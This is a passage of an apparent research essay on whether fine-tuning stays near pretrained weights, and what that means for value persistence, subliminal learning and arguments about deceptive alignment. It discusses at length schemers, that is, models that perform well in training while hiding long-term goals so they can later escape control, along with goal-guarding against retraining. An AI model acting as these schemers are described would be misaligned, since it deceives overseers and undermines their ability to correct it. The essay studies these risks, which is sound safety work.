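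The OpenAI experiment included no safety training, so the later data didn't directly oppose what the documents had taught. The disposition may have faded, or it may have been narrow from the start, appearing only on questions that resembled the documents. The effects of other midtraining have been more robust. Baines and colleagues recount that Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about its constitution (a statement of the values it should have). The benefits extended to new tests of the model as an agent and could persist through reinforcement learning.

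### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that even ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to the value in question can erase a difference between starting models. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associated concern for animals with good outcomes, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and scored them with 26 questions about animal welfare.

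| Ordinary examples seen afterward | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial gap is weak evidence about the effect of the data's form, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million. The gap's disappearance is more informative, because nothing in the ordinary examples conflicted with compassion. A model could have fitted them and kept its concern for animals. A spillover like the one in the two-weight example could explain the loss, if the weight changes that improve ordinary answers also lower the score for compassion.

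The test doesn't measure only values, though. Ordinary instruction training raised a base model's score from about 10 percent to between 17 and 20 percent, presumably by making it better at answering questions. The same improvement may be why both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they started with a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. But Tice and colleagues also used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, and a value learned from a few thousand documents through a LoRA adapter may be weaker. Neither study measured distances between weights, so we can't tell from their disagreement whether the models that kept their values had stayed closer to their starting points.

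### Does reversal take more training?

The dispatch experiment shows that a few contrary examples can reverse an inherited goal. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that went against the goal from midtraining. The copy trained on text about the charter then followed it 13 percent of the time, down from 90. The copy trained on text about profit chose the more profitable crew 46 percent of the time, down from 92.

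This doesn't refute proximity bias. The closest-solution theorem concerns only solutions that fit the data, and the contrary examples rule out the inherited rule, while the opposite rule fits every example. But a model could also fit the data by keeping its old rule and treating the 164 examples as exceptions, as a strong inherited goal might lead it to do. Instead, both copies largely gave up the old rule. This agrees with the calculation in which doubling the distance to the target added only a few training steps, but agrees poorly with the slow reversals of the diagonal network.

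The goal persisted in ordinary conversation, where the charter copy given contrary examples showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as the copy that wasn't. But it had also begun to follow the charter less often when doing so cost more. An interview with the model would have suggested that its goal had survived, although its choices showed that it mostly hadn't.

A theory of how fine-tuned behavior rebounds gives another reason to expect reversals. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide the change in a model's rate of aligned answers into a driving force, which comes from the data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current outputs. Let p be the probability of an aligned answer. In the simplest version of the theory, which considers a single token, the rebound force is

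−p × c₊ + (1 − p) × c₋,

where c₊ is the chance that two aligned answers drawn at random are identical, and c₋ is the same for misaligned answers. If both chances are 0.5, a model that is aligned 90 percent of the time feels a force of −0.4, and one that is aligned 10 percent of the time feels a force of +0.4.

So the force pushes the model back toward the middle from either side, whichever behavior it learned first. In this theory, a rebound after safety training would occur even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained state, although people often interpret experiments in which safety training wears off as showing such a return. The theory assumes that the relations between the outputs' slopes stay roughly constant during fine-tuning, as they do in the kernel regime.

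Huang and colleagues also found that a model that had been aligned, then lost the behavior through further training, relearned it faster than it had learned it the first time. They saw this with refusals of harmful requests, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of a model's writing. Plot twists returned similarly quickly in the story models. Both results suggest that earlier training leaves something behind after the behavior has gone, but that applies to any earlier training, including a previous round of fine-tuning. None of these experiments compares how much training it takes to reverse a disposition with how much it takes to add a compatible one to the same model.

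### Subliminal learning

The starting weights matter most visibly in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a language model, the teacher, is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says it's the cat. The effect appears mainly when the teacher and student share a starting model.

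Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why a shared start matters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a version of the argument for a single training step. Suppose the teacher and student both start at θ₀, and the teacher then moves a small distance d. Let J be the table of slopes that shows how each output on the student's training inputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

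Δ = η JᵀJd.

To see whether this step takes the student toward the teacher, multiply it by d:

d·Δ = η |Jd|².

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never takes it away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on, and takes it closer unless the teacher's move left all the outputs on those inputs unchanged. If the teacher's move was a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that penalises not loving cats, the student's step lowers that loss too, or at least doesn't raise it.

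The two-weight example shows why this can fail when the student and teacher start from different weights. A teacher moves from (3, 0) to (4, 0), so it rewards pleasing more, and it now scores the input (1, 2) at 4. A student that also starts at (3, 0) scores that input at 3. Matching the teacher's score moves the student to (3.2, 0.4), so it rewards pleasing slightly more. A second student, trained on the same teacher score, starts at (0, 3) and scores the input at 6. Matching the teacher moves it to (−0.4, 2.2), so it rewards pleasing less than before.

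The theorem covers only one step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps keep moving in the right direction only if the slopes don't change much and the difference between teacher and student keeps the same direction. When the teacher moves farther, the student at first gets a clearer signal, but it may recover a smaller share of what the teacher learned.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small image classifier. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. A student with the same random starting weights learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55 percent of real digits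 correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

The student's gradient pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78 percent of the steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A temporary penalty for moving the spare outputs away from their starting values reduced accuracy only to 49 percent. This weak but persistent alignment was enough to transfer much of the skill, even though the training data had no visible connection to it.

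### Why the theorem doesn't explain the language models

In language models, the effect tends to vanish under full fine-tuning, the setting closest to the theorem. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared there, and that with LoRA it rose and then fell as they increased the adapter's rank. The effect also depended on the context. At rank 32, a student trained on the outputs of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9 percent. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with GPT-4o, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

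Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw the effect only with LoRA, and found that it needed an optimizer such as Adam and failed with stochastic gradient descent. They trace it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity along this direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student from the same model can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also changes its favorite animal.

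Their account supports the prediction about accessible features. For 16 animals, they added the corresponding direction to the original model and checked how often it then named that animal. The more the direction affected the model's answers, the more the trained student adopted the preference, with a correlation of 0.75. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, the direction never changed the answers, and students didn't acquire the preference. Students could also learn random directions, but these didn't correspond to any recognizable trait.

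The account also explains why the trait rarely passes between different models. A direction from one model helped predict number lists written by that model, but OLMo's directions made Qwen's lists harder to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the teacher as a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary pattern of numbers, which only a network with the same structure can decode.

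None of this isolates the effect of distance in weight space. Swapping the positions of many of a student's units before training would move its weights far from the teacher's, but gradient descent or Adam would still change its outputs in the same way, so it should acquire the trait just as well. The student's outputs need to respond to training as the teacher's do, and starting from the same weights is the easiest way to ensure that.

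### Why reuse is neutral

If fine-tuning tends to reuse what the model already represents, a developer might hope that the fine-tuned model will adopt good values from pretraining. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that a model may easily learn values that are common in its pretraining text, because training only has to teach it a pointer to something it already represents in detail. Honesty seems like a good candidate, because the pretraining text contains many descriptions of honest people and a base model could recognize honesty in situations that no fine-tuning example covers.

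The dispatch experiments give this hope limited support. In one version, the fine-tuning assignments showed the model following five of the charter's clauses, while two others appeared only in the midtraining documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model whose training had not included the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a similar test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of its rules made models less likely to follow the others. If training had taught a pointer to the whole set of rules, the models should have followed the others too.

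Even if fine-tuning reuses a feature the pretrained model already represents, it could reuse the wrong one. The nearest solution depends on the size of each feature and the starting weights, not on whether a feature is desirable. Swapping the labels "pleasing" and "true" in the two-weight example would leave the arithmetic unchanged. The dispatch models adopted profit and the charter at almost identical rates when the data fitted both, and subliminal learning can transmit a harmful disposition as well as a fondness for cats. Human text contains plenty of flattery, so a base model probably represents pleasing people about as well as it represents telling them the truth.

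A well-represented bad proxy can also be easier to train away. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be why their model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. If a small change in the weights can make a model rely on flattery, reversing that change can make it stop, provided the training data include cases where flattery gets a lower reward.

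## What does closeness to the start do to arguments about deceptive alignment?

The best-known arguments that training favors deceptive alignment describe training from random weights, so they are much weaker when training starts from a pretrained model. Other arguments take the pretrained start into account but reach opposite conclusions. In most of these, "near" means something other than a short distance between weights.

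*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose a schemer is a third possible assistant, besides the one that aims to tell the truth and the one that aims to please. Its goal is to fill the world with paperclips over the coming centuries. It knows that its developers will retrain it if it answers badly, so for now it gives whatever answers earn full reward. During training its answers match those of the truthful assistant, so both earn the same reward, and which one training produces depends on implicit bias.

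### Why a deceptive model might be the simplest

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three models that all understand exactly what their developers want. The first has the full intended goal written into it. The second aims to find out what the developers want and do it, so it needs only a pointer to the right part of its knowledge. The third, the deceptive model, has some unrelated long-term goal. Hubinger assumes that all three have the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in how much code it would take to write down their goals. A more complicated intended goal makes the full description longer, and probably the pointer too, while the deceptive model's goal can stay as short as "make paperclips".

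The counting argument supports the same conclusion by comparing the number of possible goals. Few goals would make a model value good behavior for its own sake, but almost any ambitious long-term goal could give it a reason to behave well as a means to an end. Carlsmith relies on a loose version: because scheming could arise in many ways, we should take it seriously unless something in training works against it. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25 percent that standard training methods would produce scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

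The deceptive goal would probably be only slightly simpler than honesty. Carlsmith estimates that a model with a trillion weights needs at most about a million of them to represent a concept like honesty. But a schemer needs that concept too, because it has to imitate an honest model, so it saves only the weights that would make honesty its goal. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick one out as its goal. At one weight per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of the network.

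Whether such a small difference in simplicity matters depends on why training favors simplicity. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, a goal that is 40 bits shorter is about a trillion times as likely. Carlsmith finds another mechanism more convincing, in which a simpler goal frees some weights for other uses and so raises the reward slightly. Freeing fifty weights in a trillion would then make almost no difference. Deception also slows the model down, as Hubinger accepts, because the model has to work out repeatedly that playing along serves its goal. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit from simplicity.

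### What should one count?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Nearly all the functions that give the right answers on those 992 problems fail on most of the others. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but it does well on them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence that training will produce one, and they put the probability of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

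Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argue that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose a program has 100 bits and the rule for addition takes 20 of them. The other 80 can take any value, so 2^80 programs add correctly. Memorizing the training answers takes 60 bits and leaves 40 free, so there are only 2^40 memorizing programs, whatever they do on new problems. Counted this way, programs that generalize far outnumber those that memorize, and the parody fails.

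But the count then doesn't settle whether deception is likely. If the machinery for scheming takes 30 bits, any long-term goal will do, and a pointer to honesty takes 50 bits, deceptive programs outnumber honest ones by about a million to one. If the machinery takes 70 bits, honest programs outnumber deceptive ones by the same ratio. Nobody knows these figures for a neural network. One of the critics in that discussion asks what counting programs adds once they are weighted by simplicity, and it's hard to see a good answer.

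*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a related point with a puzzle about circles. Suppose a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its endpoints at random, 1/2 if they pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if they pick its midpoint. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning without a description of how the line was drawn, and for an AI model the equivalent description has to include pretraining.

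People still use the counting argument. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) write that there are in some sense vastly more schemers than models that simply seek reward. A commenter replies, much as Belrose and Pope's critics did, that such a count is valid only if it is based on what neural networks tend to learn.

### What changes when the start is a pretrained model

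Hubinger's simplicity argument applies to what he calls a world of low path dependence, where similar training runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. Some of his evidence comes from Mingard and colleagues' work on networks with random weights, so that evidence doesn't directly apply to fine-tuning.

"Low path dependence" also covers two claims. One is that runs from the same starting weights give similar results, and the other is that runs from different starting weights do. Only the first is true in the linear model, where the final solution depends on the starting weights but not on the order of the examples. Fine-tuning could therefore be highly predictable and still depend entirely on the pretrained model.

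Pretraining does start from random weights, so one could apply the simplicity argument there instead. But Hubinger guesses that pretraining on text won't produce a deceptive model, because predicting text is itself a simple goal that gradient descent can instill directly. If he is right, deception has to arise in later training, which doesn't start from random weights.

That leaves a preference for goals that are simple given what the model already knows. This preference is much weaker, because a pretrained model already has the concepts of honesty, reward and paperclips, and making one of them its goal may be about as simple as making another. Carlsmith also draws an odd prediction from the original argument. If training selects strongly for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter, the schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal, which might be to maximize hydrogen,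 even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this, and a proximity bias would support that doubt, because it would favor goals connected to what the model was already doing.

The counting argument weakens in a similar way. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* puts the odds that a superintelligent network with random weights would be friendly at about 1 to 10^9999. The commenter's overall guess rises to about 20 percent for a network built from a pretrained model, and to perhaps 50 percent after post-training. The commenter says these numbers are only illustrations. But on this view, whether the model is friendly depends almost entirely on what pretraining and post-training do, and the enormous number of possible random networks is very weak evidence about the resulting model.

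The case against scheming has the same gap, because it relies on a tendency of networks trained from scratch. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when subtle cues show that it can get away with misbehaving. But in the simple networks that Jin and Montúfar studied, a complicated starting function stayed complicated after training. A base model that can already write dialogue for a traitor who waits for the right moment doesn't have to learn such sharp changes from nothing.

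Belrose and Pope also report an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but fail on new data. These networks scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would give 50, while an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5 percent. Yet the bad networks were usually quite close to the ordinary one in weight space. Belrose and Pope take this to show how reliably gradient descent avoids bad solutions. It also shows that two networks can be close together and still generalize differently, which is a problem for inferring a model's goal from its distance to its starting weights.

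### Do runs from one base model share mechanisms?

Robert Kirk approaches path dependence through a property called linear mode connectivity. Take two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and mix them, using

(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

for every t between 0 and 1. The networks are linearly connected if no mixture has a higher loss than the two originals. Where this holds, one can often average the weights of several fine-tuned models and get a better model than any of them, a procedure known as model souping.

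Kirk draws on experiments in which connected networks also worked similarly. Connected image classifiers ignored the same changes to their inputs, and connected versions of the language model BERT generalized to unfamiliar examples in similar ways. Fine-tuning runs of BERT often ended up unconnected, even on the same task. Runs of RoBERTa, which has a similar design but was pretrained for much longer, usually ended up connected. Runs were also more likely to end up connected if they started from versions of RoBERTa saved later in pretraining.

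Kirk infers from this that fine-tuned models share mechanisms if pretraining ran close to convergence, where further training brings little improvement. Heavy pretraining may make one set of features the most useful, so that every fine-tuning run relies on the same ones. Kirk expected the largest language models of the time to behave more like BERT, because their developers trained on the data only once and stopped well short of convergence. If so, developers would need to look inside each fine-tuned model, since two models fine-tuned on the same data might have learned different rules. Kirk presents this as speculation that experiments could test. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in the amount and variety of their data, so the length of pretraining may not be the whole explanation.

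The two-weight example shows why connectivity isn't enough to establish a shared goal. The solutions (1.2, 2.4) and (3.6, 1.2) both fit the training answer, and so does every mixture of them. The midpoint, for instance, is (2.4, 1.8), and 2.4 + 2 × 1.8 = 6. The two models are perfectly connected even though one favors truth and the other favors pleasing. Connectivity isn't necessary for a shared goal either. A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes the same function, with a slope of 2, whether the weights are (1, 2) or (−1, −2), but halfway between them both weights are zero and so is the output.

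The link between connectivity and mechanism has been found in certain real networks, but it might not hold for goals that the training data leave open. One could test this by fine-tuning the same base model many times on ambiguous data, measuring which runs are connected, and checking whether connected runs agree on questions where the true answer is unwelcome. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be reassuring in itself, because the runs could all share a deceptive mechanism.

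### Which fully rewarded goal is nearest?

Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* contains the argument that depends most openly on closeness to the start. Suppose a model comes to understand that it is in training while its goal is still a flawed proxy that earns less than the full reward. It now knows enough to earn more, but its goal gives it no reason to. According to the argument, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) will make whichever change of goal is easiest, and the easiest is to turn the model into a schemer.

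Hubinger's example is a model that tries to collect gold coins within one episode, the stretch of activity that training rewards as a unit. Removing the time limit makes the model care about gold coins forever. It then has a reason to do exactly what its developers want until it can escape their control. Hubinger describes removing the limit as a short and simple modification, whereas getting the model to care about the right thing takes many corrections.

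Carlsmith adds that schemer-like goals are so common that one of them probably lies close to any starting point. If a town has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones scattered at random, the chance that the one nearest your house is Chinese is 100/110, or about 91 percent. This uses counting better than the original argument did, because the number of goals matters only by affecting how close the nearest one is. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in a district five miles away, a Mexican restaurant two miles away is nearer than any of them. Carlsmith notes that schemer-like goals may cluster in this way, since a model that cares only about the current episode has to start caring about what happens after it to reach any of them.

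Other goals may be even closer to the start. A model with a slightly wrong idea of honesty has already had a lot of training toward honesty, and correcting that idea could be a smaller change than giving the model ambitions for the distant future. Carlsmith thinks this is especially likely if a model's goal is a tangle of habits and impulses rather than a separate component, because redirecting the whole tangle toward a distant aim would take a lot of work.

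Gradient descent also has to reach deceptive alignment by small steps, each of which raises the reward. Suppose a model gives weight w to what happens after the episode. If it plays along, it loses 1 unit now and gains 10 units later, so it plays along only if w is above 0.1. Raising w from 0 to 0.05 doesn't change its behavior, so no gradient pushes w upward. Carlsmith regards this as a fairly strong objection but doesn't think it settles the matter. One reason for caution is that language models choose their outputs probabilistically, so a small rise in w could make playing along very slightly more likely, which would create a weak gradient.

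Carlsmith defines the "nearest" goal as the one that results from the change gradient descent will in fact make, roughly in the direction in which reward rises most steeply. Gradient descent therefore chooses the nearest goal by definition, and measuring weight distance could neither support nor refute the claim. This sense of "near" coincides with closeness in weights for a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, but not for the diagonal network or under Adam, where training can end farther from the starting weights than necessary.

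Applying the argument to weights would require showing that it takes a smaller weight change to turn a partly honest model into a schemer than to make it honest. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith measures this. Dropping a time limit seems like a small change because it is a small edit to the sentence that describes the goal. The size of the change to the weights depends on how the pretrained model represents time and whether it already has the planning habits a schemer needs.

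### Does pretraining make deception more likely or less?

Mark Xu argues that pretraining followed by fine-tuning makes deception more likely than training on the final task alone, if both methods produce equally capable models. Xu assumes that pretraining produces a model that optimizes for the pretraining loss, then considers each of Hubinger's three types.

If the pretrained model has prediction as its built-in goal, replacing that with human approval is about as hard as learning approval from scratch. But the model is capable and already understands approval, so training can more easily use that understanding by making the model deceptive. If the model instead has a pointer to its training objective, a capable model might work out what the new training rewards faster than gradient descent can move the pointer. Xu admits that this argument is weaker, because the pretrained model's knowledge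 also lets gradient descent start on the pointer sooner. If the pretrained model is already deceptive, it probably expects fine-tuning and will play along with that too.

Fine-tuning preserves the starting goal only in the last of these cases, because the deceptive model earns full reward and leaves training nothing to correct. This doesn't depend on a short distance between weights, so the weights could move a long way as the model learns new skills. The first two cases conflict with proximity bias. A short move should preserve a goal of predicting text, yet Xu expects fine-tuning to turn the model into a deceiver.

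The argument also depends heavily on its assumption about pretraining. Xu says the argument is weaker if pretraining is imperfect and doesn't apply if the model is none of the three types. A base model that can continue a text in the voice of an honest doctor or a con artist may have no goal of its own in the required sense. The best evidence on whether dispositions survive is only loosely related to the argument. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining text about AI still had effects after post-training, though weaker ones, but their models had no evident plan to protect a goal.

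David Wheaton draws the opposite conclusion and puts the probability of deceptive alignment below 1 percent for transformative AI built by current methods. He argues that a model needs four things to be deceptive: a goal, concern for the long term, an understanding of what its developers want, and awareness that it is in training. In his view, the order matters because pretraining on text gives a model concepts such as following instructions and behaving ethically before it has any goals about the world. Fine-tuning then only has to make the model aim at those concepts and does not need to build a separate proxy.

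Wheaton concedes that the model's understanding of what the developers want may be flawed at first. But a model whose goal is to do what it thinks they want can't deceive them about that goal, because it sees no difference between its goal and theirs. When the flaw leads to a bad answer, training corrects the understanding and the goal together. By contrast, a model whose goal is to make paperclips could improve its understanding of the developers indefinitely without its goal changing.

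This argument comes closer to proximity bias than the others do. Pointing a model at a concept it already has should take only a small change in the weights, and experiments on feature reuse suggest that fine-tuning often works this way. But a pretrained model also has the concepts of flattery, of what a grader would believe, and of an AI that bides its time. Knowing the intended goal early doesn't help if the model also knows other goals that fit the data just as well. Wheaton finds it hard to imagine a proxy that would fit a diverse training set nearly perfectly, but "say what the grader believes" fits one whenever the labels include the graders' mistakes. Wheaton sets aside models that aim directly at reward as a separate danger. Such a model might please its graders without scheming against them, so the argument could be right about deception and the assistant could still end up with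 the wrong goal.

Wheaton also argues that long-term goals and awareness of training are unlikely to develop together, because each helps with deception only if the other is already there. This resembles the diagonal network, where neither of a feature's two weights can grow while both are zero, but one grows quickly if the other is already large. Carlsmith suspects that a model pretrained on text is already close to understanding its situation, since its training data includes so much about machine learning. In that case, a slight concern for the long term could be enough for the two to start reinforcing each other.

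A critic objected to Wheaton on different grounds, arguing that deception could improve performance in pretraining just as it could in fine-tuning, so any leap that seems too large in one stage should seem too large in the other. Wheaton replied that a slightly longer horizon wouldn't help in either stage. Pretraining lasts so long that a model would gain from waiting only if it cared about a very distant future. That answer is persuasive for a model with no long-term concerns, but less so for an assistant whose developers train it on long projects because they want it to plan ahead.

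Hubinger has since given separate estimates for different stages of training. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, recalls putting these probabilities on three possible sources of catastrophe at the beginning of 2024:

| Source of misalignment | Probability of being catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Scaling up pretraining by itself | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% |
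| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks that influence the world | 20–25% |

A bias toward solutions near the pretrained weights would matter a great deal for which persona the model adopts, because the pretrained model supplies the personas and determines which are easy to reach. With long tasks, the worry is that training rewards the pursuit of distant outcomes strongly enough to build new goals. Closeness to the pretrained weights would then protect against them only while the model stayed close, and a developer who trained for longer or with larger steps might lose that protection.

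### Would a hidden goal stay the same?

Once a model is scheming successfully, its reward no longer depends on which long-term goal it has. Hubinger concludes that gradient descent then stops changing the goal, except through regularization such as weight decay, which acts on the weights regardless of the data. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that a model that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both behave as training rewards, so the reward doesn't prevent training from turning one into the other.

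The opening post of a forum exchange argued that regularization would slowly move such a goal toward whatever goal the weights can represent most simply. That might be wanting high reward, or wanting to behave well, for its own sake, so a model that schemed for long enough might drop its hidden goal and stop scheming. Even a small gain in simplicity would add up over a million episodes, and the model would no longer spend time reasoning from wanting paperclips to behaving well.

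Several people disagreed. One pointed out that wanting reward needs its own pointer, which could be more complicated than a very simple misaligned goal. Another argued that a planner with a hidden goal doesn't have to store "get high reward" anywhere, because it can work that out when needed, so removing the hidden goal might save nothing. A third doubted that weight regularization would favor staples over paperclips. Another suggestion was that a pretrained model already represents so many concepts that many goals are about equally simple, in which case a goal built on one of those concepts might be stable.

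The doubt about regularization seems well founded. Weight decay favors small weights, which don't necessarily have a short description. In the linear example, the solution it favors depends on the units of the features. Its effect is also very weak over a normal fine-tuning run. With LoRA, weight decay acts only on the adapter, so it would gradually remove a hidden goal that the adapter had added but leave one that came from the pretrained model.

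Drift would also weaken the motive for scheming. A model that wants paperclips has little reason to pretend to be aligned if it expects training to leave it wanting staples. Carlsmith observes that the staple model would be in the same position, so scheming should work for all of the models or for none, unless they tolerate changes to their goals or find a way to cooperate.

Fine-tuning may change a model's goals even without regularization, if the goals share weights with skills. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist tries to stack well so that the machine will have no reason to alter anything else, but would probably still come to love bricks. How much of the altruism survived would depend partly on how far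 the machine had to change the brain to improve the stacking. Similarly, more of a model's hidden goal could survive if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. A strong proximity bias might therefore make it harder for fine-tuning to turn an honest model into a schemer, or to get rid of a schemer that earlier training had produced.
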